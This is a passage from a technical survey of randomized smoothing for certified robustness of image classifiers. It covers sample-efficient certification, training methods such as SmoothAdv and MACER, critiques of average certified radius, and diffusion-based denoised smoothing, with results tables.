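The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. CERTIFY is valid for any n, so the only drawback is a smaller radius or an abstention. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive scaling laws that relate the radius and the certified accuracy to n in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. They conclude that an earlier result, that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice with minimal loss, still holds under weaker assumptions.

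The table above supports the lower end of that range better than the upper. Using 1,000 samples instead of 100,000 reduces the radius by 11% at a 93% vote, 24% at a 70% vote and 35% at a unanimous one. With 100 samples, the reductions are 38%, 78% and 61%. If a radius of σ is enough, 1,000 samples do almost as well as 100,000 for any input with a decisive vote, but certifying 3σ takes at least several thousand.

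A second improvement requires no extra samples. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is looser than necessary. The bound can take only n + 1 values, one for each possible count, so its actual error rate is below α for most values of p. Voráček draws a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between the bounds for neighbouring counts. The resulting error rate is exactly α for every p, and he proves that no valid interval can be tighter.

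The gain is largest near p = 1, where the cap applies. After a unanimous vote, the new bound is (α/W)^(1/n), where W is the random number. A typical draw raises the cap only slightly, for example from 3.81σ to 3.84σ with W = 0.5 and n = 100,000. If W falls below α, however, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. This is consistent with the guarantee because it happens only with probability α, but a user who saw such a certificate would have good reason to distrust it.

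A larger reduction in samples is possible when the user only wants to know whether an input is robust at one preset radius r, which is often the case. This amounts to testing whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), and for most inputs the answer is clear early on. In Voráček's example, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, and the first 1,000 of 100,000 samples are enough to reduce the chance of a wrong decision to about two in a billion.

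However, repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopping once it is decisive would break the guarantee, because each check is another chance of a false certificate. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) therefore fixes a few stages in advance and divides α equally among them. Each stage draws fresh samples, then certifies the radius, gives up, or moves on to a much larger batch. In Voráček's comparison, the stages use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples.

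Voráček replaces the fixed stages with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that *all* contain the true probability, with an overall chance of at least 1 − α. The user can then look after every sample and stop at any time. He constructs such sequences in two ways:

- The first recomputes the interval only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allows an error of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th power. These allowances add up to α however long the sampling continues. The interval's width shrinks at the best possible rate.
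- The second uses an imaginary betting game for each candidate probability p. A correct bet on a vote for the class pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true probability, the game is fair, and by a theorem known as Ville's inequality the chance that a starting fortune of 1 *ever* grows to 1/α is at most α. The method splits each bet according to the votes so far and discards every p whose game has reached that fortune. The values that remain form the interval.

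On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for the staged scheme. At radius 2 the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the betting method was also faster, taking 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5, with almost the same certified accuracies.

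These savings mostly disappear if the user wants the radius itself. Narrowing the interval for p_A to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 samples on average, twice the standard number. Inputs whose p_A is very close to the threshold also need many samples, because the number required grows roughly as the inverse square of p_A's distance from the threshold.

For users who want a radius, Chen and colleagues (2022) vary the number of samples by input. According to Voráček, their method first makes a crude estimate of p_A, then chooses an n that should keep the loss of radius below a preset amount. That limit is only approximate, but the certificate remains valid as long as the final bound uses fresh samples. The benefit looks modest. Lin and colleagues measured times of 6.6 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 109.9 seconds on ImageNet, and certified accuracy fell by about two percentage points or more at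 most radii. Delattre and colleagues instead use the network's Lipschitz constant to narrow the interval.

Ugare and colleagues (2024) address the case where someone has already certified one network and needs certificates for a similar one, such as a compressed version. Certificates can carry over because similar networks rarely disagree on noisy copies. If the first network's p_A is at least 0.95 and the two disagree on at most 1% of copies, the second network's p_A is at least 0.94. Bounding a rare event also takes few samples. If the networks agree on all of 1,000 copies, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on their disagreement rate is 0.7% at α = 0.001. The failure probabilities of the two bounds add up, so each bound needs a slightly stricter α. The first network still needs its full set of samples.

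### Guarantees that hold only on average over inputs

All of these methods still sample noisy copies of each new input. RRISE, by Park and colleagues, instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, so certifying a new input takes one forward pass (a single run of a network). The training targets come from ordinary sampling, done once in advance.

Such a network will sometimes overestimate p_A, so RRISE subtracts a safety margin from each prediction. It computes Clopper–Pearson bounds for a separate set of calibration images, records how far each prediction exceeds its bound, and sets the margin large enough to cover all but a chosen fraction of these differences. This technique, called conformal calibration, guarantees that the corrected prediction is below the true p_A for at least a stated share of future inputs, provided they come from the same source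 as the calibration images.

RRISE came within 0.84 percentage points of standard sampling on four image datasets, measured by the share of images with a correct prediction and any positive radius. But Park and colleagues ran this main comparison with a failure probability of 0.25 for every method, so one certificate in four may be wrong, compared with one in a thousand in the usual setup. They also used only 10,000 samples for the sampled certificates. Because of the preparation, RRISE needs less total computation than standard sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, and less than methods with adaptive sample sizes only after about 200,000.

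The meaning of the failure probability matters even more than its size. In CERTIFY, the randomness comes from noise that the user draws afresh, so the guarantee holds for any input, including one an attacker chose. In RRISE, it also comes from the choice of input, and an attacker can look for inputs on which the second network is overconfident. A certificate at a clean image x shows that g is constant nearby, but the deployed system returns the answer of the second network, an ordinary network that runs on the image as received. That answer may change on an altered image and may still come with a positive radius. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee can fail when the input distribution shifts, and an attacker shifts it deliberately.

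*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) addresses this weakness with ProxC, a method that replaces the certificate with a rule that approves or rejects a prediction after one forward pass. For example, the rule may check whether the network's confidence on a noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. A false approval occurs when the rule approves a prediction that an attack has flipped. Calibration limits the rate of false approvals, averaged over clean inputs, for every attack up to a preset length.

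The proof applies the 1/σ-Lipschitz bound to the probability of a false approval, so a perturbation of length r can raise that probability by at most r/σ standard deviations. With r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, calibrating the false-approval rate to 2.7% before any attack keeps it below 5% under attack.

On ImageNet at those settings, standard smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 forward passes each, and ProxC approved 56%. ProxC used one pass for the check and 50 to choose the label by vote, which cut the total number of passes by a factor of 39. A second mode, which uses ProxC for the easy images and standard certification for the rest, approved 72% with 829 passes per image. The radius of 0.14 is small. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not of approvals, so with 56% approved, up to about 9% of the approvals could be false. Zargarbashi and colleagues also note that the limit does not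 apply to any particular image, class or group. That may be acceptable for a content filter that handles millions of images, but much less so where a single decision has to be safe.

### Replacing the samples with a formula

Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, is meant to avoid both the noisy copies and the noise training that smoothing normally needs. It approximates the network near x by a linear function, so that Gaussian noise in the image becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. The method draws 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes little compute, and applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to them. Certification time fell to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi, it fell from 691 seconds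 to 1.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues present the result as a formal guarantee, but the Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and f's actual votes. Their theorem bounds only the error of the second approximation, up to an unspecified constant and for sufficiently small noise in the scores. It does not cover the linear approximation, which is accurate only for short noise vectors. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image typically has a length of about 28.

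The paper's own results suggest that the new method's error is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, standard sampling certified the correct class for 8.4% of images at radius 0, and the new method did so for 85.4%. With 100,000 samples, the standard estimate of p_A is nearly exact, so a conservative confidence bound cannot explain the difference. If both figures refer to the same network and images, the new method reports p_A above one half for at least 77% of all images where sampling does not. Its output may be useful as a quick score of how stable a prediction is, but it is not a lower bound on p_A, and the radii computed from it are not certificates for g.

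## How should the base classifier be trained?

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but it gives a useful radius only if f labels most noisy copies of an image correctly. Training does not affect whether a certificate is valid, because CERTIFY tests the finished network. Researchers can therefore use any training heuristic, though a bad one reduces accuracy or the certified radius.

### Training on noisy copies

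An ordinary network fails under noise because noisy images differ greatly from its training images. In high dimension, Gaussian noise almost never leaves an image close to the original. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high σ, the distributions of natural and noisy images barely overlap, so a network can do well on natural images and badly on noisy ones. This explains why standard sampling certified only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images when Lin and colleagues applied it to networks trained without noise.

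The usual remedy is noise augmentation. The trainer adds fresh noise, with the same σ as in certification, to every training image and keeps the original label. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness*, write the objective as the average, over images and noise, of

−log F_y(x + ε),

where F_y is the softmax score that the network gives to the correct class y. A low value of this loss forces a high p_A. Whenever f mislabels a noisy copy, the correct class has at most half of the total score, so the loss on that copy is at least log 2, or 0.69. If the loss for an image averages 0.1, f can therefore mislabel at most 14% of its copies, which gives a radius of at least 1.06σ.

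The choice of σ remains a compromise. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives full results for ImageNet networks trained with only noise augmentation, and these agree with the 2019 figures of Cohen and colleagues. The table shows certified accuracy in percent. The radius 0 column is essentially accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
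|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 57.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 12.2 |

The best entries at radii 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 match the 2019 headline results, and the radius 0 column shows the corresponding accuracy on unaltered images.

An image counts toward certified accuracy at radius r only if p_A, the probability that a noisy copy is assigned to the top class, is at least Φ(r/σ). For a radius of 0.5, that means 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0. More noise lowers this threshold but makes each copy harder to recognize, and at this radius the second effect is larger. Of these noise levels, only σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of 2.0, because the number of samples caps the certifiable radius below 2.0 at the other two.

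### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Noise augmentation teaches f to recognize noisy copies of training images, but g also has to be right at nearby images that an attacker would choose. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore combine noise augmentation with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, treats each training image as follows:

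1. Draw m noise vectors, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Move the image in several small steps, up to a preset ℓ2 distance, so as to lower the correct class's average score over the m noisy copies.
3. Add the same m noise vectors to the altered image, and train f to give all m copies the correct label.

The attack in step 2 has to target g, not f, so it maximizes −log of the *average* score of the correct class. The attack that Cohen and colleagues used maximizes the average of −log of the score, which can select the wrong point. Suppose the correct class scores 0.9 on nine noisy copies of one point and 0.000001 on the tenth, but 0.4 on all ten copies of another point. The average of −log is higher at the first point (1.48 versus 0.92), so the older attack selects it, although the correct class still wins nine votes out of ten there. The −log of the average is higher at the second point (0.92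 versus 0.21), so SmoothAdv selects that one, where a rival can win every vote.

Salman and colleagues also tried a gradient estimate that needs only the network's outputs and works even on hard votes. Unlike SmoothAdv's estimate, it is unbiased, but the resulting attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample. Ordinary adversarial training of f gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv.

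On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0, and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. The network architecture and certification procedure were unchanged, so the gain came from training. The main drawback is computation, because each attack step runs the network on all m copies.

### Maximizing the radius directly

Since the certified radius has a formula, it is tempting to put it into the training objective and skip the attack. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, start from the two ways in which an image can fail to count towards certified accuracy: either g misclassifies it, or g is right but the radius R is too small. They assign a loss to each:

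loss = −log(smoothed score of the correct class) + λ × max(t − R, 0),

where t is slightly larger than the desired radius, λ is a weight, and the second term applies only to images that g classifies correctly. Once R passes t, the second term is zero and the image no longer pulls on the radius.

Sampled votes have no useful gradient, so Zhai and colleagues' method, MACER, replaces them with averaged softmax scores, for which the radius formula also holds. On ImageNet, MACER took 39% less training time than adversarial training.

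The restriction to correctly classified images matters because a network rewarded for the radius of whichever class is winning can lower its loss by being confidently wrong. Feng and colleagues tried this reward and found that it made training unstable for that reason. Their method instead rewards a low score for the strongest *incorrect* class. Lowering that score enlarges the radius when g is right, since the class is then the runner-up, and helps to correct the mistake when g is wrong, since the class is then the winner. CERTIFY's short formula does not account for the runner-up and would miss part of this benefit, so they pair the method with a certification procedure that bounds p_A and p_B separately.

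### Making the votes agree

A cheaper approach is to penalize disagreement among noisy copies. Li and colleagues' 2018 work already included a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for a clean image and for a noisy copy. Jeong and Shin, in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), compare the noisy copies with their own average. If F̂(x) is the average of the softmax outputs over noise, the term they add to the ordinary loss is

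λ × average of KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + ε)) + η × H(F̂(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far each copy's output is from the average, and is zero when all copies agree. The entropy, H, measures how undecided the average is. Without the entropy term, a network could minimize the KL term by giving every copy the same vague answer. The method needs no adversarial attack, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) still uses it because it is the fastest of the competitive options.

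Two later methods from overlapping research groups adapt training to the smoothed classifier's confidence. SmoothMix (2021) calibrates that confidence during training. CAT-RS (2023) separates easy inputs from hard ones, applies a different loss to each, and searches near the sampled noise for vectors that mislead f.

Horváth and colleagues, in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, make the votes more consistent by using an ensemble as the base classifier. To see why this helps, suppose that the correct class's lead over its only rival varies roughly normally with the noise, with a mean one standard deviation above zero. The correct class then wins 84% of the votes, and the radius is σ. Averaging the scores of ten such networks keeps the mean lead the same. If the networks' leads have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts the variance by 45%, which raises the vote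 to 91% and the radius to 1.35σ. Each noisy copy then takes ten times the computation. Averaging hurts an image whose mean lead is one standard deviation below zero, where the correct class's share drops from 16% to 9%.

### Average certified radius and its critics

Most of these later methods were judged by their average certified radius (ACR), the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with a radius of zero for every image that g misclassifies or on which CERTIFY abstains. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in percent. The last row shows their own method.

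| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1 | 50.3 | 35.9 | 22.6 |
| SmoothMix | 0.738 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

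Every method after plain noise augmentation certifies about half of the images at radius 0.5. The later gains are all at larger radii, and the methods with the highest ACR tend to classify fewer unaltered images correctly. MACER was reported to have a higher ACR than adversarial training, but SmoothAdv's is slightly higher here and at the other two noise levels.

Sun and colleagues argue that the field should abandon ACR. Their simplest argument shows that ACR can rank a useless classifier above a good one. They compare a classifier that gives the same answer to every input with one that is always right and has p_A = 0.9 on every input. On a dataset with two equally common classes, the constant classifier is right half the time, always with the largest radius that the sampling can certify. The ranking can depend on the number of samples. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier has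 the higher ACR with 50 samples (0.565 to 0.544), the lower with 100 (0.750 to 0.756) and the higher again with 200 (0.913 to 0.909). With the standard 100,000 samples, its ACR would be about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for the other classifier.

This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Under standard settings, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. No training method optimizes ACR directly, but researchers who select methods by ACR will tend to favour ones that neglect hard images. The newer methods leave more test images with p_A near 0 than noise augmentation does, and also more with p_A near 1. Sun and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could have a high ACR and never learn some people's faces.

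To test the point, they tried to raise ACR by deliberately neglecting hard images. Partway through ordinary training with noise augmentation, their recipe deletes every training image whose p_A is below 0.4 or 0.5. It then trains more often on the images with the largest estimated radii, and it replaces random noise vectors with nearby ones of the same length that mislead f. The recipe discarded 20% of the training set at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0. It still achieved the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. On ImageNet it achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over noise augmentation.

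This shows convincingly that a high ACR is no evidence of broad robustness, but not that every gain in ACR comes with worse performance on hard images. When the ingredients were tested separately at σ = 0.25, deletion alone left accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images almost unchanged (81.2%, compared with 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. The misleading noise caused most of the drop in accuracy on unaltered images, lowering it to 76.7% by itself. At σ = 1.0, however, deletion alone lowered that accuracy by almost five points. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

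In place of ACR, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, as long as the number of samples and α are fixed. Where these vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated from many samples. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for fewer samples without running the network again. For example, with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01, a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of about 0.81, and 31.6% of images reach that level with their recipe. One model counts as better than another only if it has more images above each p_A threshold from 0.5 to 1. By this standard, neither method is better in most pairs, and plain noise augmentation has the most images above thresholds up to about 0.65.

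### Results in 2025 and 2026

Since 2019, training methods have improved the best certified accuracy at each radius much less than they have improved ACR. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, without extra training data. Each row reports the result of the best model for each radius.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
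| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues, 2019) | 73 | 58 | 38 | 29 | 18 | 16 |
| Focus on easy images (Sun and colleagues, published 2025) | 69 | 59 | 39 | 29 | 21 | 18 |

The comparison somewhat favours SmoothAdv, because Salman and colleagues chose from a large set of models with different attack settings, while the last row's results are chosen from only three models. Even so, the difference between the first and second rows is far larger than that between the second and third. ImageNet shows the same pattern. At radii 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, the best results among all the methods that Sun and colleagues compare are 56%, 27% and 17%, against 56%, 28% and 17% for SmoothAdv in 2019.

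Extra data has helped more, though only at small radii. With pre-training and semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25 but stayed at 18% at radius 2.0. The highest certified accuracies at small radii now come from large pretrained models that remove the noise before classifying. Specialized training still leads at large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which adapts the noise level to each input, calls the network trained on easy images the state of the art at these radii. That network certifies 21% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0, whereas Sun, Mao and Vechev measured 5% for an off-the-shelf denoising model, though with a tenth as many samples.

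## Can a pretrained classifier be certified without retraining?

The training methods above all produce a new network for smoothing. This is no help to the customer of an online image-recognition service, who can send it pictures but can't change it, and it is a burden for an owner who would rather not maintain a second model. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, proposed leaving the classifier alone and cleaning up its input. (Lin and colleagues also set out to avoid noise training, but the radii that their formula gives are not certificates.)

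### A denoiser in front of the classifier

A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy image and returns an estimate of the clean one. Denoised smoothing places a denoiser D in front of a fixed classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier:

f(x + ε) = classifier(D(x + ε)).

The theorem holds for any f, including a denoiser followed by a pretrained classifier, so PREDICT and CERTIFY run unchanged. The certificate also covers attacks on the denoiser, because the denoiser is part of f. Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attacker's perturbation, and stronger attacks soon broke them. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. If it does this badly, accuracy and radii fall, but the certificates remain valid.

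Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ and compared two objectives. One minimizes the squared distance between D(x + ε) and x. The other, the stability objective, minimizes

−log F_c(D(x + ε)),

where c is the label that the fixed classifier gives to the clean image and F_c is its score for that label. The stability objective gave higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, presumably because it preserves what the classifier relies on. It requires gradients from the classifier, which an outside customer doesn't have. For that case, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with other pretrained classifiers as stand-ins.

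On ImageNet at radius 0.5, an ordinary 50-layer network certified 4% of images without a denoiser, 31% with a denoiser trained using surrogate classifiers, and 33% with one trained using the network itself. The same architecture trained on noisy images certified 52%. Salman and colleagues also applied the method to four commercial services, from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai. With CERTIFY's usual settings, each certificate would require about 100,000 calls to the service.

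### Matching the noise to a diffusion model

Better denoisers closed the gap at small radii. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a pretrained diffusion model, which is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. During training, such a model sees mixtures of a clean image x and standard Gaussian noise z:

x_t = √α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × z.

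The timestep t sets the proportions. As t grows, α_t falls from 1 towards 0 and the mixture becomes noisier.

Smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, so its noisy copies have a different form. Multiplying a copy by √α_t makes the image parts agree. The noise parts then agree too if

s² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

where s is the noise level on the diffusion model's own scale. These models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, which is twice the usual range, so s = 2σ. For σ = 0.25, the procedure runs as follows:

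1. Add noise to the image and stretch the result to the −1 to 1 scale, where its noise level is 0.5.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = 0.25, which means α_t = 0.8.
3. Multiply the noisy copy by √0.8, or about 0.89.
4. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep to estimate the noise. Subtract the estimate and undo the multiplication.
5. Classify the resulting image and count the vote.

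One diffusion model can work at every σ, because its training covers the whole range of noise levels. Training on the full range also makes it a better denoiser at any single level. Carlini and colleagues trained several CIFAR-10 denoisers and tested them at σ = 0.5 with a fixed classifier. The classifier labeled 60% of the denoised images correctly when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level, 68% when it was trained on three levels, and 72% when it was trained on the full range.

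### Why one step did better than many

A diffusion model normally generates an image in hundreds of steps. In each step, it estimates the clean image, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and adds a little fresh noise. The resulting images are sharper than those made in a single step, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers classify them less accurately.

They suggest that the first step already has all the information the noisy copy contains about the original. Later steps add fresh noise, which can only destroy some of this information, and the model fills the gaps with plausible details. In their examples at σ = 1.0, a single step gave blurry but mostly faithful pictures, while the full process gave realistic pictures that often showed something else.

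Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain the blur in *DiffSmooth*. They prove that the single-step output is close to the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy copy, weighted by probability. The gap depends on the model's training loss.

The fresh noise seems to be what lowers accuracy, not the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a sampler that takes 18 steps without adding noise. At σ = 1.0, it raised accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 36% to 54% for a convolutional classifier trained only on that dataset, and from 51% to 54% for a larger pretrained one. However, the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy, and these figures are accuracies on individual copies, not certified accuracies.

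### Certified accuracy with off-the-shelf models

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier that correctly classifies 88.6% of clean images. BEiT was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. The table compares the best certified accuracy at each radius, in percent.

| Method | Extra data | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
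|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | No | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best specialized training up to 2022 | No | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Custom denoiser | No | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | Yes | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The gain at radius 0.5 is large, and accuracy on unaltered images at σ = 0.25 is 83%, compared with 67% for noise augmentation. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results for all radii up to 2.0, but in their table specialized training is slightly ahead from 1.5 onwards. At 3.0, their system, which has nearly a billion parameters, does little better than a 50-layer network trained on noisy images.

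Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results help separate the effect of the extra data. The diffusion model in these experiments had 50 million parameters and was trained only on CIFAR-10. One classifier was a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They tested each classifier as it was and after fine-tuning (further training) on denoised images.

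| Classifier | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning helped the Wide-ResNet at least as much as switching to the larger pretrained classifier would have. SmoothAdv with extra data still beats all four at radius 0.75 (52%) and 1.0 (40%). The ranking at 0.25 is unclear because Carlini and colleagues list SmoothAdv at 75%, while its inventors reported 81%.

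Later measurements of the same ImageNet pipeline vary a good deal. At radius 1.5, the original figure was 38.1%, but *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al.) reports 34.8% and *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen et al., 2022) reports 47.0%. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little, so most comparisons below are between results from the same paper.

### When the denoiser invents content

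Carlini and colleagues attribute the weak results at large radii to the diffusion model adding features that were not in the original image. When an image is extremely noisy, the model may produce features of another class, and the classifier then predicts that class. If the predictions vary across noisy copies, p_A falls and the radius shrinks. If most copies are assigned the same wrong class, the smoothed classifier returns that class, possibly with a large radius.

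Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write out the error. If ẑ is the model's estimate of the noise z, then

denoised image = x + s × (z − ẑ).

A given error in the noise estimate distorts the denoised image four times as much at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

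If mismatch is the problem, training the classifier on denoised images should help. Hedayatnia and colleagues draw a noise vector, adjust it to make the denoised image harder to classify, and then train the classifier to label that image correctly. The table shows their ImageNet results, in percent, for a BEiT classifier with 87 million parameters.

| Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
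| Unchanged | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on random noise | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on difficult noise | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled certified accuracy at radius 3.0 with the same denoiser. Fine-tuning cannot recover information that the noise erased, so much of the loss at high noise seems to come from the classifier being unused to denoised images. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure has a standard error of three to five points.

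On 500 CIFAR-10 images, they report 46.6% at radius 1.0, which would beat the 40% from the best specialized training. This result needs confirmation because their figure for ordinary fine-tuning, 42.8%, is also six points higher than Carlini and colleagues measured on the full test set with a different network.

Another option is to drop the denoiser and adapt the classifier itself to noise. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) do this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and freezes the rest of the pretrained model. They report certified accuracy of over 98% on CIFAR-10, 20 points above the best denoised smoothing, and over 61% on ImageNet, which they call comparable to diffusion denoising. The abstract gives no radius for these figures. The ViT that Carlini and colleagues used classifies 97.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so 98%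 would be very surprising at any substantial radius and should not be compared with the figures above.

### Voting within each noisy copy

DensePure makes use of the random multi-step process that Carlini and colleagues rejected. Each run of this process in effect draws one clean candidate x′ for the noisy copy x̃, with probability proportional to

p(x′) × exp(−‖x′ − x̃‖² / (2s²)),

where p(x′) is how common such an image is in the data. A candidate is therefore likely if it resembles real images and lies close to the noisy copy. A single draw can easily belong to the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues therefore draw 40 candidates for each noisy copy, classify them all, and let the majority decide that copy's one vote. The theorem allows a randomized base classifier, so CERTIFY still works.

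Their tests support this reasoning. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy when the inner vote was used but lowered it otherwise. On ImageNet, DensePure reached a certified accuracy of 67% at radius 1.0 and 42% at 2.0, compared with 60% and 31% for single-step denoising with the same models. Each run takes ten steps, and repeating the runs for the vote brings the total to 400 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this requires a lot of computation.

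DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy of the image once, adds several small random noise vectors to the result, and averages the classifier's scores over these versions. Repeating only the classification takes less computation than repeating the denoising too. The classifier must be trained on noisy images, so DiffSmooth improves on specialized training but still needs it.

The noise added after denoising matters because denoised images are too clean for a noise-trained classifier. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a SmoothAdv network with extra training data certified 63% without a denoiser and 66% with a denoiser and added noise. A noise-trained network with a denoiser but no added noise certified 55%. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues report that certified accuracy improved from 36% to 53% at radius 1.5, but they also report 48% at radius 1.0. Both figures can be right only if they come from different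 classifiers, because a single classifier's certified accuracy can't rise with the radius.

### Several noise levels with one denoiser

One diffusion model handles every noise level, so the defender doesn't need to choose a single σ for all images. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) uses one fine-tuned diffusion model to smooth each image at one of several levels. According to Sun and colleagues, the method chooses the highest level at which it can still certify the image.

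In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues compared this method on ImageNet with fixed noise levels of σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. It was about as accurate as σ = 0.5 on unaltered images (75% to 74%) and as σ = 1.0 at radius 2.0 (25% to 24%). At radius 0.5, however, it certified only 56%, while a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64%. They point out that the highest workable level is often not the best one. An image that barely passes at σ = 1.0 gets a small radius, even if it would have had a larger one at σ = 0.5.

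### The cost per certified image

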